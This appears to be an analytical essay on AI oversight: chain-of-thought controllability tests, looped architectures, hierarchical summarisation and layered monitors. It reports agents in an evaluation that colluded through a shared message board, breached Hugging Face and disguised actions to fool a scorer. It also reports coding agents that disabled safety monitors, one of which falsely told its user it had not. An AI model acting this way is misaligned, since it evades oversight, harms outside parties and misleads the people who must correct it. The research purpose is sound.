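A model that can control what it writes in its chain of thought could leave out anything a monitor might flag. To measure how much control models have, OpenAI and outside researchers built CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs an ordinary test question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. Controllability is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

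In March 2026, models were very bad at controlling their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for 13 reasoning models. The models generally understood the instruction. They often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking it, but kept breaking it anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring them helped only slightly.

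Larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both reduced it. In one small open model, controllability fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It said it didn't know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low, and promised to report it for future models.

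OpenAI's newer models are much better at following instructions about how to write their chains of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on chains of thought of similar length, because long ones are harder to control. In those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. On one physics question, the models were told to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether to comply and then didn't. Astra did the whole calculation in alternating case and got the right answer.

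UK AISI tested Astra separately and found a similar change. It also measured how well the model does mathematics when it has to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. The last row of the table gives the length of competition problem that each model solves this way about half the time.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that follow an instruction, in OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
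| Samples that follow a constraint on the chain of thought, in UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of problem solved without a chain of thought | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row matters most for the argument from necessity because it suggests that Astra can do far more without writing anything. UK AISI cautions that it had little time for testing and that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

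Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, whereas the March findings showed no such increase in earlier models. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. Rewarding a model based on its chain of thought can teach it to hide its reasoning, but OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant reward depended directly on Astra's chain of thought. The increase coincided with the improvement in what Astra can do without a chain of thought, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

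A model that can control the text of its chain of thought doesn't necessarily hide anything in it, and the system card reports monitorability separately. Astra's results are worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra often writes a very short chain of thought, or none, which leaves the monitor little to go on. When OpenAI compared long chains of similar length, the difference largely disappeared in several tests but remained in two. In one of these, on health questions, a patient's stated opinion changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that appeared unrelated to the opinion.

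Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on some measures. Its actions and final answers gave a monitor more information, and on the same health questions its final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often. But part of this improvement came from the monitor's difficulties with the older model. A monitor that saw everything, including the chain of thought, generally still did worse with Astra.

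OpenAI also instructed Astra to avoid detection, and it sometimes succeeded. Monitors that could see its actions were much better at detecting sabotage than those limited to the chain of thought. Even so, OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was deliberately doing badly on a test. In OpenAI's tests of how Astra behaves without such instructions, it broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

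The evidence that necessity still holds comes from problems that Astra can't solve without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that normally take it at least 1,000 tokens, as a secret addition to a programming task. A monitor that saw the full record always detected the extra work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. The risk may therefore be largely limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues would have predicted this, but the range of such misbehaviour has grown.

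UK AISI could generally follow Astra's chain of thought, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. It also has some preliminary evidence that the chain of thought gets harder to follow late in a long task. Outsiders may see less of the reasoning, because they usually receive a summary instead of the chain of thought. In UK AISI's tests on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing.

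Astra may not be typical. GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI added to the system card later that month, followed the instruction in 23.2% of cases, only a little more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2025 OpenAI ran its monitorability suite on models from other developers: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1. A limited search found no comparable results for other developers' current models, so it is unclear whether they have changed in the same way.

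### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Shortly before the release, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Astra was a looped Transformer. An ordinary Transformer passes each token through its layers once. A looped one can send it through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once. Opaque serial depth therefore grows with the number of loops. It doesn't accumulate over the whole text, as it would with latent reasoning, because the model still writes an ordinary token after the last loop.

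*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the days before the release, collects the reactions. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI answered that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He called the reporting confused, but he neither confirmed nor denied the loops. He also said monitorability was getting worse for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

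Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, welcomed the figure but said that it could reflect an adjustable setting that is currently low. If OpenAI can increase the number of loops with little or no further training, it might do so under competitive pressure. He asked whether Astra could already run at much greater depth, whether it was unusually good at reasoning without text, and whether its design made greater depth an obvious way to improve the next model.

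The post is moderately reassuring about the last question. In published research, the largest looped model, with 20 billion parameters, uses two loops, while a much smaller one was trained with an average of 32. This suggests that many loops may not be worth the extra computation in large models. But the post relies on a language model's summary of that research, most of which its author had not read. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar Astra is to these models.

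People also disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger, another author of the position paper, has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without writing. By his count, GPT-3 performs about 400 per token, so a model like it could loop 250 times and stay within the limit. He evidently counts larger operations than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, so their figures aren't comparable. Irving thinks such a limit is far too generous. Experts in circuit complexity have told him that a bound on depth guarantees very little unless it is very low, and he doesn't consider a depth in the hundreds a real bound.

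The results published with Astra support his concern. According to the forum post, a study of open models found that about 1.3 times as many layers were enough to double the length of problem that a model could solve without a chain of thought. UK AISI's figure for Astra is 8.6 times that for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 3.1 doublings. If the same relation held, the number of layers needed to explain the whole increase would be

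1.3³·¹ ≈ 2.3

times as many. This is a very rough extrapolation. The study had several confounding factors, repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and better training can improve a model without making it deeper. It does show that a factor of two in depth could matter a great deal.

The system card answers only part of what Greenblatt asked. UK AISI's result suggests that Astra is unusually good at reasoning without text. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause the increase in controllability, but those changes could still have caused the improvement in reasoning without text. Pachocki's figure applies to Astra as it is now, so we still don't know whether its depth could be increased.

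OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well outside training. It has not specified the limit. It is also studying alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text.

### What decomposition would add if readability fell

Nobody appears to have tested whether decomposition would make up for unreadable chains of thought, so what follows is reasoning, not a finding.

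When people can read what an ordinary Transformer writes, splitting its work into separate contexts doesn't reduce opaque serial depth, because every token is a readable step either way. Separate contexts still give control over what information each call receives, which is useful for other reasons.

This changes if the reasoning inside each call becomes unreadable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a set of connected model calls as one large computation, interrupted wherever readable text passes from one call to another. Suppose a system does 10,000 steps of latent reasoning in one call. People can read nothing until the end. If a program instead splits the work into 100 calls of 100 steps each and passes only text between them, the longest unreadable stretch is 100 steps. The same would be true of a model that reasoned in a private shorthand but had to pass its results between calls in plain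 English.

The messages between calls would have to stay readable, though. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, training two steps together for the final result was enough to produce a message with a hidden meaning. A developer who rewarded 100 calls for their joint success would risk hidden meanings in every message passed between them. The program would also have to prevent the calls from communicating in other ways, such as through an unreadable shared memory.

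Even if the messages were readable, a supervisor couldn't see the reasoning inside each call. They could see that one call received the question "How many members did the band Guster have?" and answered "three", but not why. This may be enough for the kind of supervision Ought wanted when people can check the answer. But on a question about economic policy, many of the steps would be judgements that nobody can look up, so the missing reasons would matter.

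A model that can do half an hour's mathematics without writing may also solve the whole problem before the first message, because some call has to read the original question to divide it. The model could then choose subquestions that lead to that answer, much as it might word them to fit a user's hint. The record would contain an argument for the answer but wouldn't show how the model reached it.

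Such an argument can still be worth having. If every step is true and the conclusion follows, it doesn't matter that the model reached the conclusion first. But the argument would be poor evidence about the model's intentions, which are what a CoT monitor looks for. If people can no longer read a model's reasoning, decomposition could therefore partly replace it for checking that the model's work is correct, but much less for finding out whether the model is planning something.

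Designers could use weaker models to make it harder for one call to solve the whole problem. A small model that can't solve it in a single call has to rely on other calls and the messages between them. MAKER completed its million moves with a small model, although people had supplied the plan. Someone would still have to divide the harder questions, and a strong model doing that could steer the result through its choice of subquestions.

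Decomposition with weaker models also has a simpler alternative, which is to run a smaller model for longer in a single stream. This produces more readable reasoning but performs slightly worse, a loss OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. OpenAI also got more information from its models by asking follow-up questions after they answered, mostly from the new chains of thought rather than the replies. As long as some reasonably capable models write readable chains of thought, both methods are probably cheaper than dividing every task into separate calls. Decomposition would have a clearer advantage if latent reasoning improved so much that even small models stopped writing down their reasoning.

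## Does splitting up the work of checking help oversee long agent runs?

One person can read a model's whole chain of thought about two bands, but a group of agents working for days produces far more text than anyone could read. Overseers have to divide the reading, and they now give most of it to other models. The evidence that dividing the reading helps is strongest for noticing open misbehaviour and for answering questions with definite answers, and weaker where the meaning of one part of the record depends on another.

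### The record of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Within three days, hundreds of them were breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how the benchmark would score them.

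Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed these events for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At one minute for each message or file, reading them all would take

70,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,167 hours

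or about 29 working weeks. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the reasoning and actions of one agent, and many of these ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to get through them.

People familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that its evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. But volume doesn't fully explain why nobody stopped the agents. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour weren't running during this evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool had already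 raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month before that, another team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board. Dividing the reading better helps only if the people who receive the result recognise what it means.

### What the agents' reasoning revealed

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents openly acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers.

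The agents also wanted to deceive the scorer. They believed it would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers, and at least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with the record. The investigators found disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though all of these actions were small tests. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the expected answers, which they had worked out within hours.

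The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. One wrote, "Could strategically manipulate trajectory evidence? Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why agents assumed this. They suggest that the models may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their chains of thought because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them.

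This made the incident a favourable case for CoT monitoring. A monitor that read a single transcript and knew nothing about the other agents had a good chance of finding an open statement of wrongdoing. Raising an alarm therefore didn't require combining evidence from different parts of the record.

To explain the incident, the investigators had to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that came, directly or through others, from one coordinating agent. A single transcript could show that an agent had accepted a request, but not how much of the group's work came from the same source.

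### An investigation by nested agents

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large nested trees of subagents. This resembles Ought's thought experiment about assistants who have their own assistants, except that the models decided how to divide the work. The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits and by their last visit could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. They say a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI help.

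The analysis agents in turn produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Their analysis was difficult to check because a message or a piece of reasoning meant little without the surrounding text. For some time, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. They had to defer substantially to the analysis agents, so part of the original problem of having too much to read returned with the analysis.

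Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a lot of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. That judgement is about the quality of the reviewers, and it doesn't show that dividing the work caused the errors, because the same model might have made them when working alone.

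A reviewer can also make mistakes because of what it reads. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was examining. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to private Hugging Face code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewer to look at the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents had approved the change.

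Separate contexts might prevent this, much as they kept a user's hint away from the model that counted Guster's members. A reviewer who sees the action and the rules, but not the agent's justification, can't be persuaded by it. But that reviewer would also lack the best evidence of what the agent intended, and OpenAI's 2025 tests found that monitors do much better when they can read the chain of thought. I expect one reviewer of each kind, with a person checking the cases where they disagree, to do better than two of the same kind.

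Wijk and colleagues also couldn't rule out that their reviewers had lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the researchers used to analyse it. The researchers noticed no specific lies but weren't confident they would have caught them. Splitting a record among copies of one model offers little protection if all the copies are inclined to mislead.

The investigators could rely most on small checks with definite answers. To find out whether they had nearly all the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. They tested their method for estimating when each action took place by comparing its estimates with the exact times of 20 actions.

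Sampling works well for estimating proportions but is very bad at finding rare events. If 3% of the messages had come from unknown agents, a random sample of 100 would have missed all of them only about one time in 20, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But if only 10 of the 70,000 messages and files mattered, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 1.4% of the time. Finding those 10 requires a system that checks every message and file.

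### Summaries of summaries

One way to look at everything is to shorten it first. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer, and it needed a way to notice misuse that nobody had foreseen. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the method it adopted:

1. A model summarises each interaction separately. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred, recording what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result.
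2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It cites interactions that support its conclusions.
3. The model also classifies how harmful the use appears to be. People read the reports that this classification picks out, then check the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Hierarchical summarisation adapts earlier research on recursive summarisation. The best-known example is a 2021 OpenAI project, with Paul Christiano among its authors, in which a model summarised passages of a book, then summarised the summaries until it had covered the whole book. People who hadn't read the book could judge a higher-level summary by comparing it with the summaries it was based on. The project directly applied factored cognition to supervision.

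The method can reveal patterns that no single interaction shows. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website, but one who asks thousands of times may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its list of harms didn't explicitly cover them.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. If these rates hold for a user with 300 interactions, about 12 summaries will be too inaccurate and about 6 too incomplete. This hardly matters if the user runs a click farm, because the pattern will still be obvious from the other summaries. But if only one interaction contains evidence of harm, its summary has about a 2% chance of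 leaving out something important, which a model at the next level can't recover. The chance may be higher for harmful interactions, which could be harder to summarise.

The second-level reports are harder to evaluate because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues say these reports were highly reliable in practice, but give no figure.

### Screening in layers

Another approach is to give most activity a cheap check and save expensive ones for the cases that look worst. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind already used such a sequence against attempts to get around their models' safeguards. OpenAI described a broader system for its own agents in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which it published in October. It has four layers:

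1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. Another model reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. According to Business Today, it can read the full transcript.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the transcript with evidence from elsewhere, such as network logs, and decides whether to alert a person.

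The comparison with outside evidence is useful because transcripts aren't always accurate, as the disguised actions in July showed.

Checking runs in layers leaves fewer for a person to read but can miss more misbehaviour, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 of 100,000 agent runs contain serious misbehaviour. A reviewer that is cheap to run flags 90% of the bad runs and 1% of the innocent ones, so it passes on 9 bad runs and about 1,000 innocent ones. A second reviewer, which has the same error rates but makes its errors independently, reads those runs and flags about 8 bad ones and 10 innocent ones. A person then has about 18 runs to read instead of 100,000, but the two reviewers together miss about 2 of the 10 bad runs, while either would have missed 1 on its own.

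If both reviewers read every run and either could alert a person, together they would catch 99% of the bad runs. But the person would have to deal with about 2,000 false alarms, and the more expensive reviewer would have to read all 100,000 runs. Developers therefore have to decide how much misbehaviour they can tolerate missing to keep the work manageable.

OpenAI tested its system by replaying the recorded behaviour from the July incident. According to NDTV Profit, in the replay the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene. However, the company ran the test itself after the incident, and Diario TI found no published independent validation. Staff may also not act on an alert, as in June, when they let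 an evaluation continue after receiving one.

A case from live training is better evidence. In September 2026, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This shows the system can work outside a replay, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it will.

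Neither result isolates the benefit of layers. The original evaluation ran without these monitors, so the replay compares the new system to a run that had almost no monitoring. Since the agents often described their plans openly, a single monitor reading each agent's reasoning might have raised the alarm just as early.

### Factored cognition or triage

Triage means sorting cases by urgency so that people can spend their time on the ones that most need attention. That is a different purpose from establishing whether a piece of reasoning is sound, but a system can use factored cognition for either one. What matters is how it divides the work and what it does with the results:

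| System | Who reads what | What happens to the results | What people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's 2020 experiment | Each judge reads one step of an argument | A claim passes only if the judges find every step likely to be valid | Every step |
| Hierarchical summarisation | A model reads each interaction separately | A model combines the summaries into a report | Flagged reports and some of the interactions behind them |
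| OpenAI's layers | Successive monitors examine fewer cases in more detail | Each monitor decides whether a case needs more attention | Cases that lead to an alert |
| METR's investigation | Analysis agents divide the record among subagents | The agents write reports for the investigators | The reports and selected extracts |

I consider hierarchical summarisation, which Anthropic uses for triage, a simple form of factored cognition because it answers a question about the whole by combining results from separate contexts. OpenAI's layers are mostly triage, because each one addresses roughly the same question as the one before, but with more information and computation. The later stages do divide the work by question, with one investigator looking for security incidents that require action and another looking for behaviour that researchers should study. METR's investigation had the most elaborate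 decomposition, but people could read only a small part of the resulting work.

In all three newer systems, unlike in Ought's experiment, people check only selected pieces. Judges in a debate also skip most claims, but they can rely on an opponent to attack the false ones. When a summariser or low-compute classifier selects the pieces, there is no opponent to point out what it dropped.

Christiano and colleagues expected that people with helpers would often supply the reward for training a model. OpenAI deliberately avoids using its monitors this way. When a monitor flags behaviour during training, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. In its October post, it said it had seen agents continue to exploit rewards while hiding this in their reasoning, and it doesn't want to encourage that. A divided check used only to flag behaviour can be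 useful without becoming something the model is trained to satisfy, but it also doesn't directly teach the model to behave better.

Like CoT monitoring in general, the systems at Anthropic and OpenAI look for misbehaviour and don't establish whether an agent's work is correct. METR's investigation came closest to Ought's problem, because the analysis agents were doing research whose conclusions people needed to trust. It was also the case where people felt least able to check what the agents gave them.

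### How restrictions get lost between agents

When agents divide a job among themselves, the rules for that job can get lost. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents had weakened safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes how the instructions changed during this work.

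In one case, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from another project. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the work to a subagent, it asked for monitoring only "as appropriate" to the code they were copying, and both took this as permission to leave the monitor out. Astra reported that the work was complete and didn't mention the missing monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

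Such losses compound like errors over a long task. If each handoff had a 95% chance of preserving a restriction, the restriction would have about a 60% chance of lasting through ten. A single agent can also forget or reinterpret a rule during a long run, but each handoff adds another chance to leave something out, because a model has to restate the job.

This kind of change is hard to notice when a reviewer reads one agent's context at a time. The looser wording appears to the subagent as an instruction from the parent, and in the parent's own context it can look like a routine summary. The reviewer has to compare the instruction the parent received with the one it passed on.

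That comparison would make a good subquestion. A reviewer could receive just the two instructions and decide whether the second keeps every restriction in the first. The texts are short and the question is clear, so a person could check the answer in about a minute. Explicit decomposition helps because a handoff leaves a written message at a known place in the record, whereas a single agent's interpretation of a rule can shift anywhere in its reasoning.

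The other case shows that comparing instructions wouldn't be enough. A researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to create test tasks from employees' comments on a workplace chat service, and told it not to send messages. The agent eventually applied this rule to the monitor's safety alerts and had a subagent suppress them. Help Net Security reports that both agents at first thought the rule didn't cover alerts. According to the Japanese news site Mynavi News (2026), the subagent was the first to think it might. In both accounts, the agents initially meant to keep the alerts on, before the parent agent ordered the subagent to turn them off.

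Here the restriction survived, but the agents applied it to something the researcher hadn't meant it to cover. The subagent didn't prevent this because it took its orders from the parent. A reviewer meant to catch a parent's mistakes needs to be able to refuse the parent's orders or report the mistakes to someone else.

Both cases came to light on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring. Either way, an important rule is safer if it doesn't depend on agents passing it along. OpenAI requires an automatic reviewer for internal coding work, and has since given it specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to stop any work that lacks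 adequate monitoring.

### Reading the whole or reading the parts

Each step in an agent's run may be ordinary, while the steps together cause harm that its overseers would never have approved. If every reviewer sees only one step, all of them can give a reasonable verdict and the group will still miss the problem. Adding reviewers or making them more capable doesn't help, because each still can't see the other steps. Some reviewer has to consider the steps in combination, as the second level of hierarchical summarisation does for a user's interactions.

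A long run can fill an agent's context more than once, so the agent has to summarise its earlier work before it continues. Even a capable reviewer model can't take in the whole run at once if its context is the same size. It has to work from summaries, search for relevant passages or divide the reading with other reviewers. The longest runs therefore have to be divided somehow, and the practical question is which way of dividing them loses the least information.

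There is little direct evidence on whether splitting up the work of checking helps oversee long agent runs. Sumers and colleagues measured the quality of their summaries but didn't compare their method with a single reader of the same interactions. OpenAI's replay result doesn't include a comparison between its layers and a single monitor using the same amount of computation. METR's investigation was a single case. *Factor(T,U)* tested factored cognition and reports that it strengthens the monitoring of AI systems that developers don't trust.

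Research on automated audits suggests that detection depends heavily on the type of misbehaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that audits before release caught models that sabotaged work openly, though people still had to read transcripts, and that automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage. This fits the July records, where agents wrote openly about cheating but reviewers still described some of their conduct too charitably.

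The experiments on doing tasks in pieces give two further hints. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for the right answer among five copies of a model, the copies did much worse than a single copy that had all of it. This is a reason not to divide a record among reviewers who then exchange only their conclusions. But Zhang and colleagues found that recursive calls helped GPT-5 most when the answer depended on nearly every pair of lines in a long text. Looking for a restriction that changed between two agents is similar because it involves comparing many pairs of instructions. In Zhang's test, however, the question specified what to compare, whereas a person overseeing agents may not learn which two passages they needed to read together until something has gone wrong.
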